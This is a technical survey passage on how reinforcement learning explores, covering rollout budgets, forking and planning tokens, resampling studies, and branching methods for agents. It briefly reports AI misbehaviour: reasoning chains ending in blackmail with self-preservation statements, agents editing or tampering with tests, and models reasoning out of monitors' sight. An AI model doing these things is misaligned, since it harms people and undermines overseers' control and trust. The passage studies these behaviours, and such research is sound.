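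A developer can avoid many of the wasted episodes without using larger groups for every prompt. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first run a few test episodes on three times as many prompts as they need. They keep the prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75% and use the rest of the budget on those. Ordinary GRPO with groups of 64 or 128 needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many episodes as this method to reach the same accuracy. With groups of 16, it needed at most 1.4 times as many, and almost the same number in two of the four cases.

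This saving could make the model less likely to learn rare strategies. With groups of 64, Kim and colleagues use 16 test episodes, so a prompt with a single success falls below the threshold and waits for a later pass through the data. The model doesn't train on that success, even though ordinary GRPO would have given a rare success a large advantage. Average accuracy fell slightly when they removed the lower threshold in a separate test, so the threshold can help average accuracy even though it can discard the episodes that matter most for discovering new strategies.

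Differences in reward don't show whether two successful episodes used different approaches. Counting strategies, as in the comparison of Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning, measures this more directly. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies in 16 responses, or about six responses per strategy. Falling policy entropy during training would tend to increase this repetition.

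The number of distinct strategies in a group grows much more slowly than the number of episodes. Suppose a model has five strategies for a problem and uses them with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. On average, a group of 16 episodes contains 2.9 of these strategies and a group of 512 contains 4.4. The larger group has 32 times as many episodes but only 1.5 times as many strategies, although the additional strategies are the rare ones. Most of the additional episodes repeat strategies already in the group, which can make the update more precise but doesn't broaden the search.

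A model can solve more problems at least once without using more approaches. In *GlyphBench*, the model trained on the benchmark's own tasks had higher average accuracy than one trained on maths, but with three attempts per problem, it solved no more problems at least once. Neither score shows whether a model has learned a new method for a problem that both models could already solve.

The division that gives the best average accuracy depends on the budget. Small groups and short limits do well early, but larger groups and longer limits overtake them later. The experiments provide much less evidence about novel behaviour, because they score whether answers are right, not how the model reached them. A test of discovery could give several runs the same number of tokens but different episode lengths, set up a task in which a rare strategy earns the reward, and record when the model first uses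 that strategy and whether later updates make it common.

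## Which tokens in a chain of thought are decisions

Finding decision points in real text usually starts with *token entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \ln p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ and the sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Suppose a model writes "Now factor the polynomial" with these invented probabilities:

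| Token | Options at that position | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Now 50%, Next 50% | 0.69 |
| factor | factor 40%, expand 30%, substitute 20%, plot 10% | 1.28 |
| the | the 98%, this 2% | 0.10 |
| polynomial | polynomial 90%, expression 10% | 0.33 |

"Now" and "factor" both have fairly high entropy, but only "factor" is a decision, because expanding instead would start a different calculation. Replacing "Now" with "Next" would change only the wording.

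### Forking tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which link two steps or introduce an assumption. The low-entropy ones were often word endings or pieces of code and formulas. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because the reasoning can branch there.

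One test of this changed the sampling *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, separately for forking tokens and for all others. Lowering it at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. Variety therefore helps at forking tokens but does damage in the middle of a word or formula. Because the test changed all forking tokens together, it can't show how many of them matter.

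Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared updates on all tokens with updates on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Each cell gives the result for all tokens, then for forking tokens only.

| Qwen3 base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths tests | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
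| 14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. A Llama model also did better when trained only on forking tokens, but it scored so low either way that Wang, Yu and colleagues find this result less convincing. The experiment suggests that most useful learning happens at high-entropy tokens. It doesn't show that 20% of tokens are decisions, because the 8B model did about equally well when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50%.

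The benefit also depends on training details. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B-Base with the published script. The resulting model beat ordinary DAPO by about six points on each AIME test but not on MATH500, an easier set. When they applied the same 20% rule in their own DAPO set-up, it did worse than DAPO on all three tests. Choosing the top 20% of tokens within each answer, rather than across the batch, then raised the scores by 8 to 13 points. Ranking tokens across the batch can keep most of a long, uncertain, wrong answer and drop all of a short, confident, correct one. These comparisons rest on single runs.

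Reinforcement learning also changes mainly high-entropy tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after training. The most likely token changed at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the original model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The new top token was nearly always among the original model's top five. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy in a sample of 2,048 accounted for 70% of the change from training.

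When Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed, the original model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random substitutions brought no gain. The match was exact because both models always wrote their most likely token, so replacing every token on which they disagreed reproduced the trained model's answer. In a more informative test, they inserted the trained model's choice only where the original model's entropy was above 1.2. This closed the whole accuracy gap for one pair of models, nearly all of it for another, and a substantial part for the other two. Entropy is therefore a good guide to where training acts, but not necessarily to which tokens are decisions. Training can more easily change the model's preference where several tokens are already close, whether they differ in substance or only in wording.

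Entropy can also be high when one token is far more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 80% and 200 others have 0.1% each, the entropy is 1.56, more than twice that of an even choice between two tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore uses the gap between the two most likely tokens instead. Conversely, *ARES* (2025) reports that words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they mark a major shift in the reasoning, perhaps because the preceding text already made the shift inevitable. *ARES* averages entropy over several neighbouring tokens, which identified critical passages better than single tokens did.

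Some entropy probably reflects confusion. When a model's reasoning has gone wrong, it may have many plausible continuations but no good ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares successful and failed answers to the same questions. The failed answers had higher entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 10. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds that tokens from failed attempts are over-represented among high-entropy tokens.

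### Planning tokens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, classify tokens by what they do. They collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". Every token in a phrase from these groups is a *planning token*, and all others are execution tokens.

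Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest varied the phrasing or the calculation without changing the overall line of reasoning. Applied to a chain of 10,000 tokens, the two papers' thresholds give very different counts:

| What to count | Rule | Number in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forking tokens (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | top 20% by entropy | 2,000 |
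| High-entropy tokens (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | top 30% by entropy | 3,000 |
| High-entropy planning tokens | fewer than 10% of those 3,000 | fewer than 300 |
| All planning tokens | more than half have high entropy | fewer than 600 |
| Planning phrases | at least three tokens each | fewer than 200 |

So the number of possible decisions falls from thousands to at most a couple of hundred, and some of those phrases probably introduce a step that was already inevitable.

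Training results suggest that a token's function matters as well as its entropy. Wang, Xu and colleagues changed GRPO so that planning tokens got 20% more credit in successful answers and 20% less blame in failed ones. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9 with ordinary GRPO, but the gains on a Llama model were small and inconsistent. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding entropy at every token lowered the MATH500 score from 77.6 to 57.4.

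The phrase list can also miss decisions, especially unusual ones. It contains only phrases that are common across solutions, so if a coding agent wrote "I could edit the test file", the filter would probably miss that important choice. Choosing which quantity to substitute into an equation would count as execution, even if the solution depended on it. A few hundred planning tokens is therefore not a safe upper limit for rare strategies.

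Percentile thresholds also don't show whether longer chains contain more decisions. If a chain doubles in length, the number of tokens in its top 20% doubles by definition, even if the second half repeats the first.

### Regenerating a chain from a chosen point

A more direct test is to return the model to a point in its reasoning, have it rewrite the rest many times, and see whether the outcomes differ. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) did this at five points per MATH500 answer where entropy had just risen sharply and five where it had not, generating 16 continuations from each. After a sharp rise, the 16 continuations gave about 10 different final answers (63%), compared with between 7 and 8 (47%) at the other points.

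A sharp rise in entropy is therefore a real but imprecise sign of a decision. Each continuation also resamples every later choice, which probably explains why even cutting the chain of thought at a nearly certain token led to so many different answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of individual sentences. They chose 10 hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At each sentence, the model generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 that began just before it, so that it could write something else. Bogdan and colleagues then kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence, and calculated

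$$\text{importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence kept})\,\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence does not change the distribution of final answers. If there are only two possible answers and a sentence raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 90%, its importance is about 0.5. A rise from 50% to 53% gives an importance of about 0.002.

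Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step, had more influence than recalled facts or calculations. An older method, in which the model is interrupted and must answer immediately, had made calculations look most important. But a calculation can be necessary without being a decision if an earlier plan made it almost certain to follow.

Planning sentences made up 15.5% of the total and sentences expressing doubt 14.0%. At the same rates, a chain of 10,000 tokens would have about 340 sentences, around 100 of them planning or expressing doubt. This roughly matches the count of planning phrases, although not every such sentence changes the outcome.

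One sentence isn't always one independent decision either, because a model can return to an idea after the sentence that introduced it is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test scenario where a model can blackmail someone. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. When the content of a removed sentence reappeared later, they removed it again, repeating this until it stopped reappearing.

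Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four removals, and their absence barely changed the outcome (importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning statements were harder to remove and had more effect. Two planning sentences in the same chain may therefore express one persistent intention, in which case counting both would overstate the number of decisions.

Sometimes no single sentence in a chain of thought determines the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer opening parts of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, together produced the answer.

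Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of single tokens by their *forking value*, the variance in the chance of success across the possible next tokens. They generated 3.58 million continuations to estimate it for 800 answers from Qwen3-8B-Base. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 62% of the forking value in correct answers and 82% in wrong ones. Effects varied widely within that 20%, and the top 0.25%, about two tokens per answer, stood out. In correct answers, a choice at one of these tokens typically shifted the chance of success by about 9 percentage points.

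These methods can miss small effects and rare choices. With 100 continuations, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, so the effect of a sentence that shifts the rate by two or three points is hard to tell from noise. A strategy that the model adopts once in 10,000 continuations would almost certainly not appear. Comparing only final answers also misses choices between approaches that lead to the same answer.

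### Whether longer chains contain more decisions

A long chain can contain several attempts at a problem. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of success rose sharply. By sentence 41 it had the correct answer, 19. A length limit that cut the chain off after the first attempt would have left the model with the wrong answer.

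This is exploration within an episode. When a strategy can begin at any point, a second attempt in the same chain may be almost as good as a new episode, although the first attempt remains in the model's context. Training results are consistent with this but don't prove it. In runs by Wang, Yu and colleagues, training only on forking tokens made answers longer and more accurate. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that answer length, accuracy and the variety of planning phrases rose together.

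The same example shows how length can grow without adding decisions. After reaching 19, the model noted the conflict with 20, checked its decimal and binary conversions, and did not explain the discrepancy until sentence 66. These 25 sentences left the answer at 19 and introduced no new approach, though they may have stopped the model from going back to 20.

Much of a chain may be dispensable in this sense. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a test on 50 samples in which deleting 80% of the low-entropy steps, or 45% of all tokens, left accuracy unchanged, while deleting random or high-entropy steps sharply reduced accuracy. The model may still have needed to write the deleted steps to reach the later ones. The evidence is also mixed, since the paper also cites a study which found that discarding high-entropy tokens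 can improve accuracy.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much the choices in a chain can matter for reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the forking values in an answer add up on average to

$$p(1-p)$$

whatever the answer's length. At $p = 0.5$ the total is 0.25. One token that settles the outcome could account for all of it, as could 25 choices that each shift the chance of success by about 10 points, or 100 that each shift it by about 5. A longer chain can divide this total among more decisions, but it can raise the total only by bringing the success rate closer to 50%.

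The limit applies to influence on success, not to the number of different strategies the model tries. A choice between two equally promising methods has a forking value of zero, even though it changes the whole solution. On a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the total is only about 0.001, yet one unusual choice may make the rare success possible. The result therefore doesn't rule out that longer chains reveal more strategies.

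Falling policy entropy is a more direct reason to doubt that longer chains contain more decisions. Zhao and colleagues plot nine training runs in which average token entropy fell to about 0.1 within the first 25 of 400 steps. If the model's important choices become as predictable as its wording, a long chain late in training could contain fewer uncertain decisions than a short one early on.

But we can learn little about the important choices from average entropy, because execution tokens dominate the average. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the entropy of execution tokens fell as models became more reliable at routine steps, while the variety of planning phrases rose, though in the Llama model it declined at first. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that after 1,360 training steps, about 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were still the same as in the original model. The tokens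 that started with the highest entropy also tended to gain the most entropy.

However, a greater variety of planning phrases is weaker evidence than it looks. Longer answers contain more phrases, and a larger sample tends to show more variety even if the model's habits haven't changed. Different phrases can also introduce the same method, so a model can vary its planning phrases more while using fewer strategies. Qwen3-14B-Base used fewer distinct strategies per question after reinforcement learning.

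High entropy doesn't guarantee exploration either. In Zhao and colleagues' DAPO run, average entropy later rose above 3 and stayed there, but final accuracy was lower than with their own method. They suspect that at such levels many high-entropy tokens are interchangeable wording.

Decisions can also be missing from the visible tokens. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

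## Experiments on agents with more attempts, more turns or branches

During an episode, an agent gets new information from its environment. A longer episode can therefore let it find solutions that it would not reach in any number of short ones. For example, to name the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to find out who the director is before it can search for that person. If every attempt ends after one search, a hundred attempts may all stop at the director's name.

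### More attempts or more turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured this with *Pass@(k,T)*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each can last at most $T$ turns. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ test episodes with that turn limit, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

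The fraction is the chance that $k$ episodes picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. An agent that succeeds in 2 of 64 episodes scores 3% with one attempt and 75% with 32.

Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a single tool, a search that returns the best match from ten paragraphs. They gave it 100 *bridge questions*, in which the second search depends on the result of the first; 100 comparison questions, whose two searches don't depend on each other; and 100 maths problems without the tool, as a control. For each question, they ran 64 episodes at each search limit (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5).

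On bridge questions, the agent solved 3% in 64 attempts without searching, but 30.7% in a single attempt with one search. Part of this gap probably comes from the agent's habits rather than missing information. After Zhai and colleagues trained the model to imitate 200 example episodes, it solved 20% of the bridge questions in 64 attempts without searching, and its score on comparison questions rose from 6% to 67%. The examples can hardly have taught it the facts behind the test questions, so the original model may often have tried to search when it should have answered.

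The comparison is fairer for a second search, because allowing one in each existing attempt doubles the maximum number of searches, just as doubling the number of one-search attempts does. The table gives the gain on bridge questions, in percentage points, before any training.

| One-search attempts at the start | Gain from doubling the attempts | Gain from allowing a second search |
|---|---|---|
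| 1 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

Adding attempts helps more than allowing a second search when there are few attempts, but the second search helps more from 16 attempts on. This is probably because a single attempt often fails by chance and another can succeed, while after 16 attempts, more of the unsolved questions need a second search. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding searches first and then attempts, but their figures don't support that order for the step from one search to two.

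Extra turns also stop helping once the agent has as many as the task needs. A third search changed the score on bridge questions by less than two points at any number of attempts, while doubling the attempts added four to nine points. On comparison questions, success in a single attempt fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five. Zhai and colleagues prove that a higher limit can't lower Pass@(k,T), but the proof assumes the agent behaves the same way under both limits. This agent evidently didn't, perhaps because it kept searching when it already had enough to answer.

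### Whether training extends what a model can reach

With many attempts, Pass@(k,T) indicates whether a model can solve a problem at all, not how reliably it does so. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used the single-turn version of this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on maths. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, the scores before and after training converged as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more reliable on problems that the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) could already sometimes solve.

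That conclusion is still disputed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which longer training expanded the range of problems a model could solve, and other work that attributes apparent gains to recombining old skills or amplifying hidden ones. On Motwani and colleagues' chained maths problems, the trained model kept a lead even at 128 attempts.

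Agents seem not to follow the pattern seen in single-turn tasks. Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train an agent on 200 questions, with up to five searches per episode. On bridge questions, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). The trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's lead disappeared.

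The evidence that the trained agent can solve a wider range of questions is weak, though. It solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. The 95% intervals for these counts, 2 to 8 and 1 to 5, overlap. A question that the base model solves 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the base model may be able to solve some of the five.

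On those five questions, the base model's first search usually found the linking name, but the model then rephrased the question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The trained agent solved them by starting with nearly the same search and copying the right name into the next one. It had become better at joining two familiar steps, which fits the case where a model assembles a strategy piece by piece.

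Imitation had the opposite effect on the same questions. The model that learned from example episodes solved 73% in 64 attempts, four points below the base model. It used an average of 14.7 different search sequences in 64 episodes, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the agent that had practised by trial and error. Zhai and colleagues also tried a bonus for retrieving a combination of paragraphs that no other episode in the batch had retrieved. That run reached 78%, but a hardware conflict stopped it early, so it is weak evidence on whether such a bonus helps.

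Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake in a grid game, writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools and querying databases. The trained models outperformed the base models at up to 128 attempts. The same was true with two other training algorithms, with two models from other families and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

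However, this lead depended on the turn limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in eight attempts, before and after GRPO training.

| Task | Maximum turns | A quarter of the turns: before → after | All turns: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 70 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| Programs | 10 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| Tool calls | 24 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
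| Database queries | 10 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model was behind on all four tasks. Some lakes are too wide to cross in so few turns, but a program or a query can be right on the first submission, so impossible tasks don't explain the deficit in programming and querying. Training made the model better at using long episodes but somewhat worse at short ones.

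### Recovery from errors

To find out where the gain came from, Zhu and colleagues compared single actions. They stopped episodes partway through, half from the base model and half from the trained one, and had both 4-billion-parameter models choose 16 next actions from each stopping point. For the frozen lake, they could calculate the exact value of each move. For programs, they counted how many tests the next submission passed.

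The trained model's actions were better on average at only 46.8% of these points for programs and 42.8% for the frozen lake. During training on programs, the score for complete episodes rose by 0.331 while the score for single submissions fell by 0.097. Both can happen with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, because an agent with ten turns loses no reward for a poor first submission if it repairs it in time.

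The trained model did better than the base model after an error. Zhu and colleagues introduced errors by making a move that led away from the goal on the frozen lake, or by having a small model damage the program. The trained model then chose better actions than the base model at 67.3% of points for programs and 65.7% for the frozen lake. When the models continued to the end, the trained model recovered from the error in 38.5% of programs and 51.3% of lake crossings, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the base model.

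The trained model also corrected real errors more often than the base model did, though an agent's own errors may be harder to notice than artificial ones. Zhu and colleagues collected 191 episodes up to the point of a faulty tool call, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

Recovery matters for exploration because an unusual action often sets the agent back at first, and training reinforces the action only if the episode still succeeds. An agent that can recover from such setbacks is therefore more likely to earn a reward when it tries something unusual.

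An agent can learn this even if some training episodes are short. Zhu and colleagues tested a variant called BudgetMix, which drew a new turn limit for each group of episodes, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and told the model how many turns were left. The limit averaged 55% of the maximum. When tested with a quarter of the maximum turns, the resulting models scored 5 to 13 points higher than ordinarily trained ones, averaged over three algorithms. With all the turns, they still scored 1 to 1.6 points higher. A mixture of short and long episodes therefore beat long ones alone, with the same number of episodes and probably less sampling compute.

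### How small shifts produce a new trajectory

A trained model can reach new solutions even if each of its actions is likely under the base model. Suppose a task needs 20 good choices in a row, and the base model makes each with probability 0.6 and the trained model with probability 0.9. The base model succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts and the trained model about once in eight. Although each good choice is the base model's most likely one, 128 attempts by the base model would almost certainly not include a success.

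Training on shorter tasks first can make each good choice more likely, so learning doesn't have to depend on that one success in 27,000. Motwani and colleagues took this approach by training on gradually longer chains.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern on Terminal-Bench by calculating the probability of the recorded episodes under each model. For single actions, they used the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the base model would write exactly that action. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, so the base model was about seven times less likely to write a typical action of the trained model than a typical action of its own. This difference is modest, given that the base model had only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of writing even its own typical action word for word.

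For complete trajectories, they added up the *log-likelihood ratio* over all turns:

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_t \left[\ln \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(r_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is everything the model writes in turn $t$, including its reasoning, and $h_t$ is the history up to that point. $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and base models assign. The sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. A value of 228 means that the trained model was about $10^{99}$ times as likely as the base model to write that exact text. In a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, a 2.3% increase in the probability of each token would be enough to produce this ratio.

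But the log-likelihood ratio should be positive on trajectories drawn from the trained model, because a model on average gives its own text a higher likelihood than a different model does. (For the same reason, the ratio should be negative on the base model's trajectories. It probably came out at 26 because Zhu and colleagues counted only successes, which training makes more likely.) A habit of wording could produce a ratio as large as the one they found. If the trained model began each of 50 turns with a phrase that the base model uses 1% of the time, that alone would add 230 to the log-likelihood ratio.

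To check whether length explained the gap, Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the two models that were on the same task and differed in length by at most 10%. The gap was still 185.9 on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 on the tool-calling tasks. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation, but differences in wording could still explain it. The comparison between plausible actions and improbable trajectories is also uneven, because the measure for actions leaves out the reasoning and the measure for trajectories includes it.

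The figure of $10^{-99}$ is also not the base model's chance of solving the task, because many different texts carry out the same strategy and many strategies may solve the task. The success rates at up to 128 attempts are therefore better evidence of wider reach than the likelihood ratio, which mainly confirms that small changes can add up over a long episode.

### Branching from a shared beginning

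Besides starting a new attempt or making one longer, an agent can return to the middle of an attempt and finish it differently. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ARPO, that does this where the model is uncertain, which extends the idea of forking tokens to agents. Dong and colleagues found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool's response, and rises more after search results than after the output of a Python program.

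ARPO starts with several complete attempts at the same task. After each tool response, the model writes a few tokens, and the system compares their entropy with the entropy at the start of the attempt. If entropy has risen enough, the system samples several continuations from that point, each with its own answer and reward. Branching stops when the task reaches its branch quota. If too few points qualify, the system uses the rest of the quota for fresh attempts.

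*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which chooses branching points at random, but only between turns. Each complete attempt becomes the trunk of a tree. Tree-GRPO then picks a few turns from each tree and has the model finish the task again from each of them.

Comparing endings that share a beginning helps to locate the decisive choice. Suppose an agent identifies the film's director, then one branch searches for his nationality and succeeds while another searches for his other films and fails. The difference must come from after the branch, because everything before it is the same. Tree-GRPO therefore adds two advantages for each ending, one from comparing it with others in its own tree and one from comparing it with all endings for the same question. ARPO keeps GRPO's usual formula, so a shared beginning gets roughly the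 average of its endings' advantages, while the text after the branch gets its own.

Branching also yields more endings for the same cost. Let a complete episode cost 1 unit. A branch from a random turn has half the episode left on average, so it costs about half a unit. $M$ complete episodes and $n$ branches then give $M + n$ endings at a cost of $M + n/2$, which would otherwise buy $M + n/2$ complete episodes. Branching therefore multiplies the number of endings by

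$$\frac{M+n}{M+n/2}$$

This ratio is 1.33 with as many branches as complete episodes ($n = M$) and 1.5 with twice as many ($n = 2M$). It stays below 2 however many branches the developer adds. Tree-GRPO's standard setting has two complete episodes and four branches, which gives six endings for the compute of four complete episodes.

The calculation leaves out the resources needed to restore the environment. Both methods mainly used search engines, which have nothing to restore, and ARPO also used short Python programs. A coding agent would need a copy of its files and running programs from the branching point, the kind of saved state that *SPROUT* uses.

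### Results at equal cost

Ji and colleagues compared branching with independent episodes at four budgets, using a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of questions that need several searches, with twice as many branches as complete episodes.

| Cost per question, in complete episodes | Endings with branching | Score with independent episodes | Score with branching |
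|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 12 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| 16 | 24 | 33.9 | 36.1 |

Branching helped most at the smallest budget, where ordinary training barely taught the model to search more than once. Branching with a budget of 4 beat independent episodes with a budget of 16. On questions that one search can answer, the gain from branching shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest.

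Most of the improvement probably came from better credit assignment rather than the additional endings. At a budget of 4, branching with GRPO's usual advantage scored 33.8, two points more than independent episodes. Adding the comparison within each tree raised the score by another three points. The split was the same at a budget of 8 with more branches per tree. With only three endings per tree, however, training collapsed when it used the comparison within trees alone.

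The choice of branching point mattered even more. When Ji and colleagues branched at random tokens, the score fell to 22.2, almost ten points below training without branches. A random token often falls in the middle of a sentence or search query, where the agent has little left to decide. The end of a turn is a more natural place for a new decision because the agent has just received new information.

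ARPO's gains over GRPO were smaller but fairly consistent. ARPO raised the average score on ten maths and knowledge tests from 56.5 to 58.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.1 to 55.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. On GAIA, a set of difficult questions for web agents, Qwen3-14B scored 43.7 with ARPO and 36.9 with GRPO.

Dong and colleagues also report that ARPO needed half as many tool calls as GRPO when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. Branching alone probably doesn't account for this. In their best mix, 8 of the 16 attempts ran from the start and 8 branched off partway. If each branch made half as many new tool calls as a complete attempt, this mix would save a quarter of the calls. It could save half only if the branches made no new calls. The model may also have learned to use fewer calls per attempt.

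### Why endings with a shared beginning are not independent

Branches that start from the same partial attempt share any mistakes already made in it. If an agent identifies the wrong director before the branches start, all of them may look up the wrong person. Six such branches give less information about how often the agent succeeds than six fresh attempts would.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much information this can cost. If the rewards of $m$ endings from one tree have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth

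$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes for estimating the success rate. Three endings with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 episodes. Since they cost as much as two, the developer would get a more precise estimate from two fresh attempts. The options break even at a correlation of 0.25. Branching can still be the better choice, because comparing endings within a tree provides information about particular decisions that fresh attempts don't.

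Results with different tree shapes fit this trade-off. Ji and colleagues trained models on 24 endings per question, drawn from different numbers of trees. The average score was 36.1 with eight trees, 36.5 with six, 37.3 with four and 35.3 with two. With six endings per question, the average was 36.8 with two trees and 33.6 with one. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the settings with fewer trees used slightly less compute. But starting from too few trees seems to lower scores, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. ARPO likewise did best when half of its endings came from complete attempts, and worse with fewer complete attempts or no branches.

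Whether branching helps an agent discover a rare strategy depends on where in the episode the strategy begins. Suppose a budget covers either 8 complete episodes or 4 complete episodes and 8 branches. If the agent must choose the strategy at the very start, branching cuts its opportunities from 8 to 4, even though the number of endings rises from 8 to 12. If the agent can start the strategy at any point, the expected number of starts stays about the same, because both options generate the same amount of new text. Branching has an advantage only for strategies that begin late in an episode, such as tampering with a test that fails near the end, because it generates more text in that part of the episode.

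Later methods choose their branching points more selectively. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoTree, which scores each possible branching point. A point scores higher when the attempts that passed through it earned a higher average reward, when the model's entropy there is higher and when the search has visited it less often. The score falls with cost and depth. When all attempts at a question earn the same reward, a small additional network estimates whether one more attempt at a high temperature is likely to earn a different reward. This raised the share of questions with both successes and failures from 58.1% to 76.3%, for less than 5% more compute.

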